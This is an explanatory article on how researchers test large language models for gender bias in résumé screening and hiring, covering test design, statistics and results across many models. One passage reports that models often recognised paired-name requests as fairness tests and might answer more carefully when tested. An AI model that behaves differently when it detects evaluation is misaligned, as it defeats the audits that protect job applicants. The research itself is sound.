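# Gender bias in large language model decisions: how résumé screening and hiring recommendations have been studied

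## Hiring, language models and what counts as gender bias

Gender bias in hiring means treating, selecting or describing applicants differently depending on whether they are men or women. Researchers have looked for it in human recruiters for decades and, more recently, in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn from large collections of text and produce text in response to written instructions. Employers use them to draft job advertisements, summarise and score applications, and suggest whom to interview. Researchers usually test a model for gender bias with paired résumés. They give it applications that are identical except for a gender cue, such as a first name, honorific or pronoun, and compare its responses.

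The findings conflict, sometimes directly. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, found that most of the mid-sized open models they examined favoured men. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, found that in their gender test, every model released since 2024 either favoured women or showed no gap. Some of this conflict comes from differences between the models, but a good deal comes from which hiring decision the researchers simulated and how they defined bias.

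### The stages of hiring

An employer advertises a vacancy, and people apply. Someone screens the applications, rejects most of them, and puts the rest on a shortlist. The employer interviews a few of the shortlisted applicants and offers one of them the job and a salary. A language model can be used at each of these steps.

A language model can write the job advertisement. This was the most common use of AI among Irish employers in a survey by the hiring platform IrishJobs, according to RTÉ's *Nearly 8 in 10 employers using AI in recruitment*. Gender can play a role at this stage, through the wording or the choice of who sees the advertisement. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi cite a study in which Facebook advertisements for careers in science and engineering reached far more men than women, even though the text was gender-neutral. Applicants use the same models to write their applications, and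 O'Bannon (2026), in *87% of Employers Use AI to Hire*, reports that 82% of hiring managers in one survey were concerned about this.

At the screening stage, a model can extract the education and work history from a résumé, score it, or say yes or no to a callback, meaning an interview or a phone screen. For the shortlist, it can rank the remaining candidates and write a paragraph about each for the hiring manager. It can also draft interview questions and summarise long answers. At the end, it can estimate a suitable salary, although People Matters' *52% of recruiters use AI tools* says humans still decide final offers.

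Most applicants are rejected before that human decision. The Irish Times' *Just one in 20 job applications gets as far the interview stage* (2026) attributes the vast majority of rejections to AI filtering. National Technology News' *ICO warns businesses over use of automated hiring tools* reports that Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, spoke to more than 30 employers and found automation most often in the early filtering of candidates. The main finding of the ICO's own account, *Recruitment rewired*, is that many employers who automate recruitment probably rely on decisions in which no person has a meaningful part. The employers volunteered to talk, so they may not be typical, but they seem somewhat unlikely to be more careless than other employers.

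It is hard to determine how many employers screen this way. The most direct figure for 2026 comes from a survey of 424 recruiters and employers by CV-Library, a British job board. Onrec's *AI CV screening risks keeping women out of the workplace* (2026) reports that 21% of recruiters said they used AI specifically to screen CVs, and IT Brief UK's *Recruiters warn AI may be screening out strong candidates* (2026) adds that 27% believed strong applications were being lost before the interview. In the United States, SHRM, the human-resources professional association, found in December 2025 that 27% of organisations used AI somewhere in recruiting. CharityJob found that 30% of recruiters at British charities had ever used AI in recruitment, up from 16% a year earlier.

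Some published figures are much higher. O'Bannon's 87% comes from a survey by the résumé company Resume Genius and is the share of hiring managers who use AI in at least one part of recruitment, which could include a manager who once used a chatbot to edit a job advertisement. MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* reports that 73% of US employers use AI in hiring decisions. The lower figures are a better guide to screening, but all these surveys asked about "AI", which covers older software as well as language models. Large employers are also more likely to use AI. SHRM found it in the human-resources departments of 60% of organisations with at least 5,000 staff, against 33% of those with fewer than 100. Since large employers also attract many applicants, the share of applications that pass through such a tool is probably higher than the share of employers that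 have one.

### Models that write and models that measure similarity

Two kinds of model do this work, and gender can affect them in different ways.

A model that writes answers produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, adds one of the likely ones, and repeats the calculation with the longer text. Gao and colleagues asked their models to act as a hiring manager and reply to each application with a single word, "yes" or "no". The decision then depends on which of the two words has the higher probability. Changing the name from Ryan to Emily may shift those probabilities slightly for every résumé, but it changes the answer only for applicants whose two probabilities were already close. A small gap in callbacks can therefore occur even when the name affects the probabilities for nearly every applicant.

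An embedding model writes nothing. It turns a text into a long list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts with similar meaning get similar vectors. To rank applicants, the software converts the job description into a vector *j* and each résumé into a vector *r*, and usually computes the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (*r* · *j*) / (|*r*| |*j*|)

The résumés with the highest values go to the top of the list. A name is part of the text, so it changes the vector a little. If the word "engineer" is slightly closer to men's names than to women's in the texts the model learned from, an identical résumé can drop a few places under a woman's name. The model gives no written answer or reason, so the effect shows only in the order of the list. The model also can't be instructed to be fair.

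Models that write answers are trained in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, including biographies, job advertisements, news and fiction. That text reflects occupational segregation (the uneven distribution of women and men across occupations) and how people write about women and men at work. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on examples and ratings of good answers, which shapes how it responds to requests and what it declines to do. Developers' views on discrimination influence the model mostly at this stage.

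Pretraining and post-training can shift a model's gender bias in opposite directions. Gao and colleagues suggest that this is why the one model from 2023 in their study favoured men while later models did not. In their view, pretraining produced the bias towards men, and newer post-training countered it, in many cases so strongly that the models favoured women. This is plausible, but they compared finished products from different years and companies, which also differ in size and training text, rather than measuring one model before and after post-training.

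### What counts as bias

Researchers use the word for at least three things.

*Unequal treatment* means that the same candidate gets a different result when presented as a man than when presented as a woman. Paired-résumé tests measure this by changing only the gender cue. The resulting difference in callback rate, score or pay is the gender gap, and it can favour either sex. Gao and colleagues hold that a screener that favours women fails the basic requirement of equal treatment, just as one that favours men does.

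A system has *unequal selection rates* when it advances a larger share of real applicants from one group than from the other. The common measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. Real applicants differ in experience and training as well as in gender, so unequal rates alone do not show what caused them.

*Stereotyped description* is gender bias in the wording used to describe candidates or jobs. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that letters of recommendation describe women in more communal terms (warm, helpful) and men in more agentic ones (decisive, assertive), and that job advertisements in male-dominated fields use more masculine wording. A model that writes candidate summaries can use similarly stereotyped language without changing any candidate's score.

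A system can pass on one of these and fail on another. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software advances everyone whose résumé shows no career break longer than a year. Sixty men and 42 women qualify. Swapping the name on a résumé doesn't change the result, so a paired-résumé test finds no unequal treatment. But the impact ratio is 42 divided by 60, or 0.70, because women take more career breaks than men. Whether the software is biased depends on whether an unbroken career is relevant to the job, which swapping names can't determine.

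Equal selection rates can be just as uninformative, because a model could recommend women half the time overall while recommending only women for nursing jobs and only men for engineering jobs. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi had models choose between an equally qualified "Mr. X" and "Ms. X" for job advertisements from an Indian government portal, then adjusted each model's cut-off so that it recommended the woman exactly half the time. Most of the models still recommended women for the jobs that paid less. The pay gap ranged from about 9% for one model to more than 50% for another, while a third recommended women for the better-paid jobs.

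Most research on language models concerns unequal treatment, largely because it is the easiest of the three to measure. Researchers can measure it without real applicants and without judging who deserved the job.

### What field experiments found about human recruiters

A gender gap in a model is more informative when compared with the gap among human recruiters. The name-swap design that researchers now apply to models follows *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004). Bertrand and Mullainathan answered help-wanted advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with fictitious résumés, randomly assigning them names that sounded White or African American. Résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. A better résumé also helped applicants with White-sounding names more than it helped those with African American-sounding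 names.

Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters (2022) applied the method on a far larger scale, sending about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of employer contact by 2.1 percentage points, the figure Keita and colleagues cite. Gao and colleagues give 1.6 points, the gap after adjusting for employer and occupation.

Those famous results are about race. For gender, Kline, Rose and Walters found no significant average difference in contact rates between male and female applicants. But the difference varied a lot between companies, with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. Some companies favoured men and others favoured women, and the two roughly cancelled out in the average.

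Occupation matters in much the same way. *On the Trajectory of Discrimination*, by Michael Schaerer and colleagues (2023), pooled 85 field experiments on gender and hiring, run between 1976 and 2020 and covering more than 360,000 applications. In male-typed and mixed occupations, employers once favoured men, but that advantage shrank and had disappeared, or slightly reversed, in the experiments from 2009 onwards. In female-typed occupations, employers favoured women, and this barely changed in over forty years. Racial discrimination has been more persistent. Keita and colleagues cite a review of more than 140 studies in 30 countries that found it widespread and little changed over time.

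So human recruiters do not uniformly prefer men. A model that copied today's recruiters would show a small average gap, with women favoured in care work and perhaps neither gender clearly favoured in engineering. It would favour men more often if it copied the older attitudes that fill much of its training text. An average across all jobs can hide either pattern, in human decisions as well as in a model's.

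Field experiments also usually stop at the callback, so they provide little evidence about who gets the job or what it pays. They can't capture differences that arise before anyone applies, either. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi point to evidence that women are more likely than men to prefer flexible jobs with shorter commutes and less likely to negotiate their pay. Screening software trained on past hiring records learns from the combined effects of employers' prejudice and applicants' choices, and it can't separate them.

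Amazon ran into this problem with an experimental tool for rating résumés. Reuters reported in 2018 that the company had built the tool from résumés it had received over ten years, most of them from men, and that it marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Amazon abandoned the tool after internal audits revealed the gender bias, as Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi recount. The tool was not a large language model, though people still cite the case as evidence about AI hiring in general. It belonged to an earlier generation of software that learned its scoring from one company's own records, without anything like post-training. It was biased against women, as those records would suggest, whereas the direction of a current language model's bias has to be measured.

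## How a paired-résumé test of a language model works

A paired-résumé test gives a cleaner comparison when it tests a language model rather than an employer. An employer who received one résumé under two names would get suspicious, so field researchers usually send résumés that differ in content and assign the names at random. A language model keeps no memory between requests, so a researcher can submit the same résumé under both names.

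### Choosing the applications and the jobs

Gao and colleagues took 6,007 real entry-level US job postings, from a mix of companies matched to the one Kline, Rose and Walters had used. For each posting they created four fictitious candidates, each with a school, degree and work history that suited the area and industry. Each candidate appeared under four names: a Black man's, a Black woman's, a White man's and a White woman's. Each candidate therefore gave two comparisons between a man and a woman, one within each race. After the researchers dropped postings with missing fields, 48,048 pairs remained for each model (6,006 postings × 4 candidates × 2 comparisons).

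Real applications are harder to obtain and to prepare. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, used a public records request to get applications for teaching jobs in a large American school district. They kept the 801 that included both a résumé and a recorded interview, and transcribed the interviews. Real applications reveal gender in many places, so the researchers removed names, titles, pronouns, colleges (a women's college would reveal the applicant's gender), and any mention of a husband or wife or of being a mother or father. They then produced eight versions of each application, one for each combination of two genders and four racial groups.

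Fictitious résumés allow much larger experiments, such as one with about 361,000 résumés described in VoxDev's *AI in hiring*. But a test with many requests may use few distinct résumés. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent more than 40,000 requests to five models, and their hiring test used 12 basic profiles, each shown under 40 names.

### Gender cues and what else they signal

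A first name is the most natural gender cue, since nearly every application has one. But Keita and colleagues point out that a name also conveys education, income and citizenship. It suggests ethnicity too, and often age, because names go in and out of fashion. If the men in a test are called Jake and Tyler and the women Dorothy and Ruth, a gap between the two groups could reflect age as easily as gender.

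Researchers compare results for men's and women's names within the same ethnic group, and they use many names. Gaebler and colleagues drew 100,000 names from North Carolina's public voter file, trained a statistical model to predict race and gender from them, and kept the 20 full names that most strongly indicated each group. These names signal race and gender clearly, but they may be less typical of job applicants. Keita and colleagues used a wider range, with at least 670 different full names in each group.

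An honorific such as "Mr." or "Ms." indicates gender even when the first name is ambiguous. "Mrs." also indicates that the applicant is married, which "Mr." does not. Keita and colleagues used both "Mrs." and "Ms." for women, so they could check whether marriage mattered. In their main salary comparison, marital status made a significant difference in only one of five models.

Pronouns after the name, as in "(she/her)", indicate gender clearly, but applicants choose whether to list them, so they may also suggest something about age or political outlook. A line stating the applicant's gender avoids most of these associations. But it is the least realistic cue in countries where applicants rarely include one, and it makes gender, the trait being tested, stand out.

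Gendered wording is more of a problem because it changes the content of the application. Keita and colleagues gave the male versions words like "decisive" and the female versions words like "empathetic". Some male versions also contained the phrase "business leader", which an employer could reasonably treat as a qualification. A gap between such versions reflects all the cues together, so the researchers ran another experiment to separate the effect of the names from that of the wording.

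Whatever cue a test uses to signal an applicant's identity, the model has to recognize it. Gaebler and colleagues checked this by showing the models the altered applications and asking only for the applicant's race and gender. The answers matched the intended identity more than 90% of the time in most cases, and the exceptions came mainly from weaker models that gave no usable answer. Without this check, a finding of no gap could mean either that the model treated the applicants equally or that it missed the cue. Vohra and Ravikiran, who didn't measure how well their models recognized what the names signaled, acknowledge that weak or uneven recognition could have shrunk the differences they found.

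### The prompt, the role and the randomness

The researcher next writes a prompt, the instruction that accompanies each application, and keeps it the same for both members of a pair. Gao and colleagues gave the model the role of hiring manager and asked only for a "yes" or "no". Gaebler and colleagues described the teaching job and asked for a paragraph on the applicant's strengths and weaknesses, followed by ratings from 1 to 5, the last on whether to hire the applicant. One-word answers are easy to count, but ratings can show smaller changes in the model's assessment, and they tend to be better when the model writes the paragraph first.

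Researchers can also vary the role they assign the model. Keita and colleagues had each model read every application both as an ordinary recruiter under time pressure and as a senior expert with fairness training.

The researcher must also decide how random the answers should be. A model gives every possible next token *i* a score *zᵢ*, and a setting called the temperature, *T*, determines how the scores become probabilities:

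*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ* / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ* / *T*)

At a low temperature, the highest-scoring token gets nearly all the probability. At a temperature of zero, the software picks that token. Gao and colleagues set the temperature to zero, while Gaebler and colleagues left it at each model's default, as an employer might.

The temperature setting affects what the test measures. Suppose a model at temperature 1 has a 52% chance of answering "yes" for a man and a 49% chance for an otherwise identical woman. Over many requests, it would advance the man three percentage points more often. At temperature zero, it would always advance the man and never the woman. For a stronger candidate, with probabilities of 80% and 77%, temperature zero would hide the difference because the model would advance both versions every time. Over thousands of varied résumés, the exaggerated and hidden differences partly offset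 each other, but with a dozen résumés they may not.

### Comparing the answers

Software then sorts the answers into usable and unusable ones. Gao and colleagues excluded any answer without a "yes" or "no". Excluding answers is harmless if unusable ones are rare or equally common for both genders. Gaebler and colleagues found that neither was true of one model, Mixtral 8x7B. About a quarter of its answers were unusable, and the rate was 1.5 percentage points higher for women. Careful researchers report the rate of unusable answers for each gender.

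For yes-or-no decisions, each pair has four possible results. The model can advance both versions, neither, only the man or only the woman. Let *n* be the number of pairs, *a* the number in which it advances both, *b* the number in which it advances only the man, and *c* the number in which it advances only the woman. The callback rate is (*a* + *b*)/*n* for men and (*a* + *c*)/*n* for women. The pairs in which both advance cancel out of the difference, so the gender gap in percentage points is

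gap = (*b* − *c*) / *n* × 100

A positive number favours men. Only the discordant pairs, those counted in *b* and *c*, affect it.

In the test by Gao and colleagues, which used 48,048 résumé pairs, GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, advanced only the man in 1,750 pairs and only the woman in 827. It therefore advanced men more often than women by (1,750 − 827)/48,048 × 100, or 1.92 percentage points.

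McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain such an imbalance. If gender made no difference on average, each discordant pair would be like a coin toss, equally likely to favour the man or the woman. The test statistic is

χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

The 1 is a small correction for counts being whole numbers. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the statistic is 922²/2,577, or about 330. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so 330 practically rules out chance.

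For ratings and salaries, researchers take the difference within each pair and average it across pairs. They often divide the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary between applicants, to compare models that use the scale differently.

### Clustering, multiple tests and the size of a gap

McNemar's test treats the pairs as independent, but they usually aren't. In the study by Gao and colleagues, each job posting supplied eight gender pairs. If something in one posting made a model prefer men, it could affect all eight, so counting them separately would overstate the certainty. The researchers therefore drew 6,006 postings at random from their set, allowing repeats, and recalculated the gap from all the pairs in those postings. They did this 2,000 times. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the middle 95% of the results ran from 1.71 to 2.13 points favouring men. When pairs share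 a résumé instead of a posting, researchers should group them by résumé, as Keita and colleagues and Gaebler and colleagues did.

Testing many models also raises the chance of a false alarm. A researcher who tests 13 unbiased models at the usual 5% threshold has roughly an even chance of finding at least one "significant" gap, if the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/13, or about 0.004. Gao and colleagues print 0.005, but the difference doesn't affect any of their conclusions. Keita and colleagues ran 555 salary tests for each role and used the less strict Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results.

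The results for Google's Gemma-4-31B show why these adjustments matter. The model advanced only the man in 499 pairs and only the woman in 586. Under McNemar's test, the probability of an imbalance this large arising by chance is about 0.009. Allowing for clustering raises it to 0.023, which is above the Bonferroni threshold for significance.

Even if that gap were real, it would be tiny, at 0.18 percentage points in favour of women, or fewer than two applicants in a thousand. A test with 48,048 pairs can find a statistically significant gap that would hardly matter to an employer, because significance reflects how strong the evidence for a gap is, rather than its practical importance.

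How much a gap matters also depends on how many people the model advances. GPT-3.5-turbo advanced 91% of applicants, so with a gap of 1.92 points it rejected about 8% of men and 10% of women. It was roughly a quarter more likely to reject women than men, which sounds much worse than a two-point gap.

A result that isn't significant also needs care, because a small test can easily miss a real gap, so it is more useful to report the range of plausible values. For GPT-5.4-mini, Gao and colleagues found a gap of 0.11 points favouring men, with a 95% interval from 0.14 points favouring women to 0.35 favouring men. A gap as large as GPT-3.5-turbo's is therefore very unlikely, though the gap may not be zero. Researchers can formalise this reasoning with an equivalence test, in which they decide in advance how small a gap would be negligible, then test whether the data rule out anything larger.

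Researchers can also plant a known bias in the data and check whether their method detects it. Vohra and Ravikiran did this with rankings of emergency patients. They recovered a planted difference of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish differences of 0.10 or less from zero. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes a study by Pavlopoulos that combined such controls with equivalence tests over 30,384 evaluations and found gender effects near zero in its basic condition. These checks make a null result much more convincing than a lack of statistical significance alone.

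### What can distort the result

A model may respond differently when the same request is worded differently, so some studies repeat the test with several prompts. *What's in a Name?* (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, 2024) used 42 prompt templates in a broader test of how names affect a model's advice. Gaebler and colleagues had GPT-4 translate their prompt into a foreign language and back to produce four variants. They also left out the interview, changed the school district and added an instruction to follow anti-discrimination guidance. The gaps in GPT-3.5's ratings varied modestly but kept the same general pattern.

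Repeating a test can introduce new errors. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their prompt, the difference between Black and White applicants appeared to change sharply. They found that the way they assigned names in the extra test had put Black names on weaker applications. When they compared equivalent applications, the apparent change disappeared. Researchers who use a subset of a paired test need to check that both groups still have the same résumés.

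Another source of error is that identical requests can get different answers, even at temperature zero. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) explains that other users' requests, processed in the same batch, can slightly alter the calculation, and that successive requests may go to different processors. So Gao and colleagues go too far in calling their temperature-zero answers deterministic. Some models, including GPT-5, don't let users change the temperature (*Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, 2025).

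Random variation of this kind adds discordant pairs in both directions, which makes a gap harder to detect but shouldn't create one. It also makes discordant pairs hard to interpret. Gao and colleagues found that Gemini-2.5-flash advanced only the man in 1,873 pairs and only the woman in 1,886. The gap is practically zero, yet the two answers differed in more pairs than they did for GPT-3.5-turbo. These differences may have been noise, or the model may have favoured men for some jobs and women for others. Sending the same application twice under the same name would help distinguish these explanations, because it shows how often the answer changes when the application doesn't. Keita and colleagues ran a small check of this kind, issuing each prompt twice for eight résumés.

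Names can also affect a model for reasons unrelated to what they suggest about a person. A model may read a common name as one token and split a rare one into several. An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, found that the number of tokens in a first name affected models' behaviour separately from the race, ethnicity and gender it suggested. They tested models on questions about everyday social situations, so the effect may differ in hiring. Researchers can address this most directly by matching men's and women's names by token count and by how common they are. Failing that, they can use many names and test whether the result depends on a few of them. Vohra and Ravikiran left out each of their 40 names in turn, and none of their main estimates changed by more than 0.02 standard deviations. Gaebler and colleagues likewise found that individual names had little effect.

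Results from synthetic résumés may not hold for real applicants. Synthetic résumés tend to be tidy and similar to one another, so a test may include few of the borderline candidates for whom a name can change a yes-or-no answer. The best solution is to use real applications. Where that isn't possible, a researcher can vary the quality of the résumés and repeat the analysis, leaving out a different one each time.

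A model may recognise the test and answer more carefully than it would in actual use. Vohra and Ravikiran examined this by showing each model one of its earlier requests in a new session and asking what the request was for. The models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time when it contained four applications that differed only in the applicant's name, but never when it contained a single application. This is reassuring for tests that present one candidate at a time, though a model's answer about a request's purpose may not reveal everything that influenced its decision.

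Asking a model about a request's purpose can also suggest the answer. When Vohra and Ravikiran offered a list of possible purposes that included a fairness test, the models chose that option for 74% of a set of requests that contained no racial contrast. When the question was open-ended, the models identified 5% of them as fairness tests.

Researchers in one study disguised their side-by-side tests by putting candidates of different quality in each request and rotating the names so that every racial group appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each place in the list. No single request then looked like a test, and the comparison came from averaging over many requests. The rotation also dealt with position bias, a model's tendency to favour a candidate because of their place in the list.

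### What a paired test cannot detect

Gaebler and colleagues drew their results from teaching applications in one district, and they warn that the direction of bias may differ for other jobs and applicants. They recommend testing a model separately for each use. An employer would also need to test the setup it actually uses, including the prompt and whether the model reasons before answering. When Vohra and Ravikiran switched reasoning on for two models, the racial difference in the models' hiring ratings shrank almost to zero.

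A more basic limitation, as with the rule on career breaks, is that a paired test measures only the response to the cues it changes. Gaebler and colleagues point out that a system could delete names and pronouns before assessing anyone and still treat women unfairly because of other details in their applications. When the researchers removed the obvious gender cues from the real applications they studied, a simple statistical model could still predict applicants' gender about as well as before.

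A model can also pass a paired test because it isn't assessing anyone properly. A program that gave every applicant the same score would have no gender gap. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, tested eight AI platforms and found that several of those that appeared relatively unbiased could not distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience. Researchers can check for this by including résumés that plainly don't fit the job and seeing whether the model scores them lower. Even a model that does may be poor at predicting who will perform well, which a paired test can't measure.

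## Tests in which the model judges one candidate at a time

The simplest way to use a model for screening is to give it one application and ask for a score or a yes-or-no answer. Most tests of this kind find that models slightly favour women. The gap is usually a few tenths of a point on a ten-point scale, or a percentage point or two in callbacks. There are exceptions. GPT-3.5, which appears in most of the early studies, favoured men in some and women in others.

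### The first tests

Akshaj Veldanda and colleagues (2023) repeated parts of Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment on a few models soon after ChatGPT appeared. Gao and colleagues report that the study found no detectable bias by race or gender, but they think the test was weak because its résumés also differed in education, experience and skills. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two other early screening tests, both of the same version of GPT-3.5. One found extensive gender and racial bias, while the other found neither but did find discrimination based on pregnancy and political affiliation.

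In *The Silicon Ceiling*, Armstrong, Liu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score résumés from 1 to 100 for ten occupations, from mechanical engineer to nursing assistant. They put 32 names on each résumé and asked three questions: how good the résumé was, how likely the model would be to interview the candidate, and how likely it would be to hire them. With 50 repetitions, this gave 48,000 scores, though all came from only ten résumés.

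The gender differences were small and depended on the question. When Armstrong and colleagues asked about an interview, women scored 0.28 points lower than men, a difference that just missed statistical significance. When they asked about hiring, women scored higher in occupations where most workers are women, but not in the others. Replacing the name with "anonymous" produced quite different scores from replacing it with "anonymized". Because such a minor change in wording can shift the scores, the 0.28-point gap is weak evidence of gender bias.

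*JobFair* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models on real anonymised résumés from healthcare, finance and construction, and found bias against men. Seven of the models scored men significantly lower in at least one industry, most of all in healthcare. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o did so in all three industries.

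Wang and colleagues also tried to find out what kind of bias this was, using a distinction from economics. In taste-based discrimination, an employer prefers one group regardless of what the applicants can do. In statistical discrimination, the employer doesn't know how good an applicant is and fills the gap with a belief about the applicant's group. A simple textbook model includes both:

score = *w* × *s* + (1 − *w*) × *μ* + *t*

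Here *s* is what the résumé shows, *μ* is what the employer believes about the average member of the applicant's group, and *t* is a fixed bonus or penalty for belonging to it. The weight *w*, between 0 and 1, is how much the employer relies on the résumé. If a man and a woman have identical résumés, *s* cancels out, and the difference between their scores is

gap = (1 − *w*) × Δ*μ* + Δ*t*

where Δ means the value for men minus the value for women. A more informative résumé raises *w*, which shrinks the statistical part of the gap and leaves the taste-based part, Δ*t*, as it was. Researchers can therefore change what the résumé contains and see whether the gap changes.

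For eight of the ten models, the scoring gap in favor of women's names didn't shrink when résumés were longer. This looks like taste-based discrimination, in which a woman's name adds a fixed bonus to the score. The term describes only the pattern in the scores, since a language model has no tastes in the ordinary sense. Employers therefore can't expect to remove such a gap by asking applicants for longer résumés.

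### Scores and ratings

Gaebler and colleagues found a similar result with the teaching applications they collected. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, four versions of Anthropic's Claude, and two models from Mistral. Across these eight models, the women's versions of the applications received moderately higher ratings than the men's, by at most about a fifth of a standard deviation. A difference that large would move an applicant from the middle of the pool to roughly the 58th percentile.

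Human employers may favour women for teaching jobs too, and 67% of the real applicants were women. Gaebler and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate the unaltered applications from 1 to 5 and found, by comparing impact ratios, that the gender gap in selection depended on the cut-off. If the district advanced only applicants rated 5, it would select women at a higher rate than men, although the estimate is imprecise. If it advanced everyone rated 4 or higher, the rates would be nearly equal.

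An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, ran a much larger experiment covering 20 entry-level jobs. For each job they downloaded 1,250 real résumés, then generated fictitious ones by drawing work experience, education and skills at random from these and assigning names at random. Each of the roughly 361,000 fictitious résumés appeared under only one name, so this isn't strictly a paired-résumé test. But with so many résumés, differences in quality between the men's and the women's should average out.

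An and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 scored women an average of 0.45 points higher than men on a scale from 0 to 100. The scores were mostly multiples of five, so if the whole gap came from résumés moving up one step, about one woman in eleven received five extra points because of her name. Women scored higher both in jobs with a large share of women and in jobs with a small share, and they still did when the model was given a full job advertisement instead of just a job title.

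The published version of the study, from 2025, added GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3-70b. All five models scored women higher than men, according to the researchers' own summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025). An and colleagues estimate that if an employer hired everyone above a certain score, the biases by gender and race would change otherwise similar applicants' chances of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

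Most of this evidence comes from American jobs and résumés, but *Gender Bias in Automated CV Evaluation* (Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa, 2026) tested GPT-4o on about 2,350 fictitious Mexican CVs for each of six occupations. The model scored every CV from 1 to 10, then scored it again after the researchers switched the first name and stated gender. Each request contained ten CVs, and the prompt described 1 as the worst and 10 as the best, so the model may have compared the candidates to some extent. The researchers shuffled the CVs into new groups for the second round to keep this from distorting the result.

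Switching the labels in both directions helped separate the effect of gender from other changes in the scores. For truck drivers, the women's CVs gained 0.15 points when the researchers relabelled them as men's, but the men's CVs also gained 0.07 points when relabelled as women's. Gender can't explain both gains, so most likely scores in the second round were about 0.11 points higher for everyone. Subtracting that increase leaves a gap of about 0.04 points favouring men, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The same calculation gives gaps favouring women in the other five occupations, from about 0.08 points for software developers to 0.27 for primary school teachers.

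Gaps of this size can matter a lot to an employer who wants only the top few applicants. For nurses, where the gap was about a quarter of a point, women's CVs made up half of the pool but about 35 of the 47 CVs that scored in the top 2%. The exact share is uncertain because so few CVs scored that high, but women's CVs also scored higher on average.

Cruz and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with real employers. If employers called back the 11% of CVs rated highest by GPT-4o across all six occupations, they would call 12.3% of the women and 9.7% of the men. In a Mexican field experiment by Arceo-Gomez and Campos-Vazquez (2014), employers called back 12.1% of women and 9.9% of men who applied without a photograph. The jobs in the two studies differ, so the close match is partly luck. Still, a model that slightly favours women doesn't necessarily differ from employers.

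Japan is a harder test of whether the pattern is universal, because women hold only about 11% of managerial positions there. Hoffstedde and colleagues wrote their prompts in Japanese and converted 60 of the JobFair résumés into the standard Japanese format. They tested each résumé with 12 men's and 12 women's first names, all with the surname Sato. Résumés with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale.

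The size of the gap varied by model. Hoffstedde and colleagues divided the average difference within pairs by the standard deviation of those differences, which gave 0.38 for GPT-4o, 0.34 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.31 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.15 for DeepSeek-V3. For Llama 3.3 70B it was 0.07, which was not significant.

### Yes-or-no decisions

The largest test of yes-or-no decisions, by Gao and colleagues, covers 13 models. The table lists the models by release date. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it uses October 2025, when Anthropic released the model, instead of the October 2024 date that Gao and colleagues give.

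| Model | Released | Share of applicants advanced | Gender gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | 1.92, favouring men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | 5.80, favouring women |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 57% | 1.85, favouring women |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 35% | 0.84, favouring women |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | 51% | 0.53, favouring women |
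| Gemini-2.5-flash | June 2025 | 45% | 0.03, not significant |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 45% | 0.68, favouring women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 46% | 2.12, favouring women |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 46% | 0.41, favouring women |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | 49% | 0.63, favouring women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 81% | 0.11, not significant |
| Gemma-4-31B | March 2026 | 53% | 0.18, favouring women |
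| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | 0.67, favouring women |

One model favoured men, ten favoured women (counting the borderline result for Gemma-4-31B), and two showed no gap.

Claude 3 Haiku advanced only a quarter of applicants, so its gap of 5.80 points means that it advanced roughly 28% of the women and 22% of the men. Its impact ratio is therefore about 0.79. US regulators treat a ratio of 0.8 or lower as a warning sign, and no other model in the table is close to that threshold. Most of the others have a gap of less than one percentage point.

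These averages can hide opposite effects that cancel out. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, ran ten bias tests on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. In one test, the models made yes-or-no decisions with the name and gender swapped. The net gap was only 0.04, about a tenth of the gap when the models had to choose between two candidates. But individual questions showed large effects, some favouring men and others women. Such a model could treat particular applicants quite differently because of gender and still pass an audit that measures only the average.

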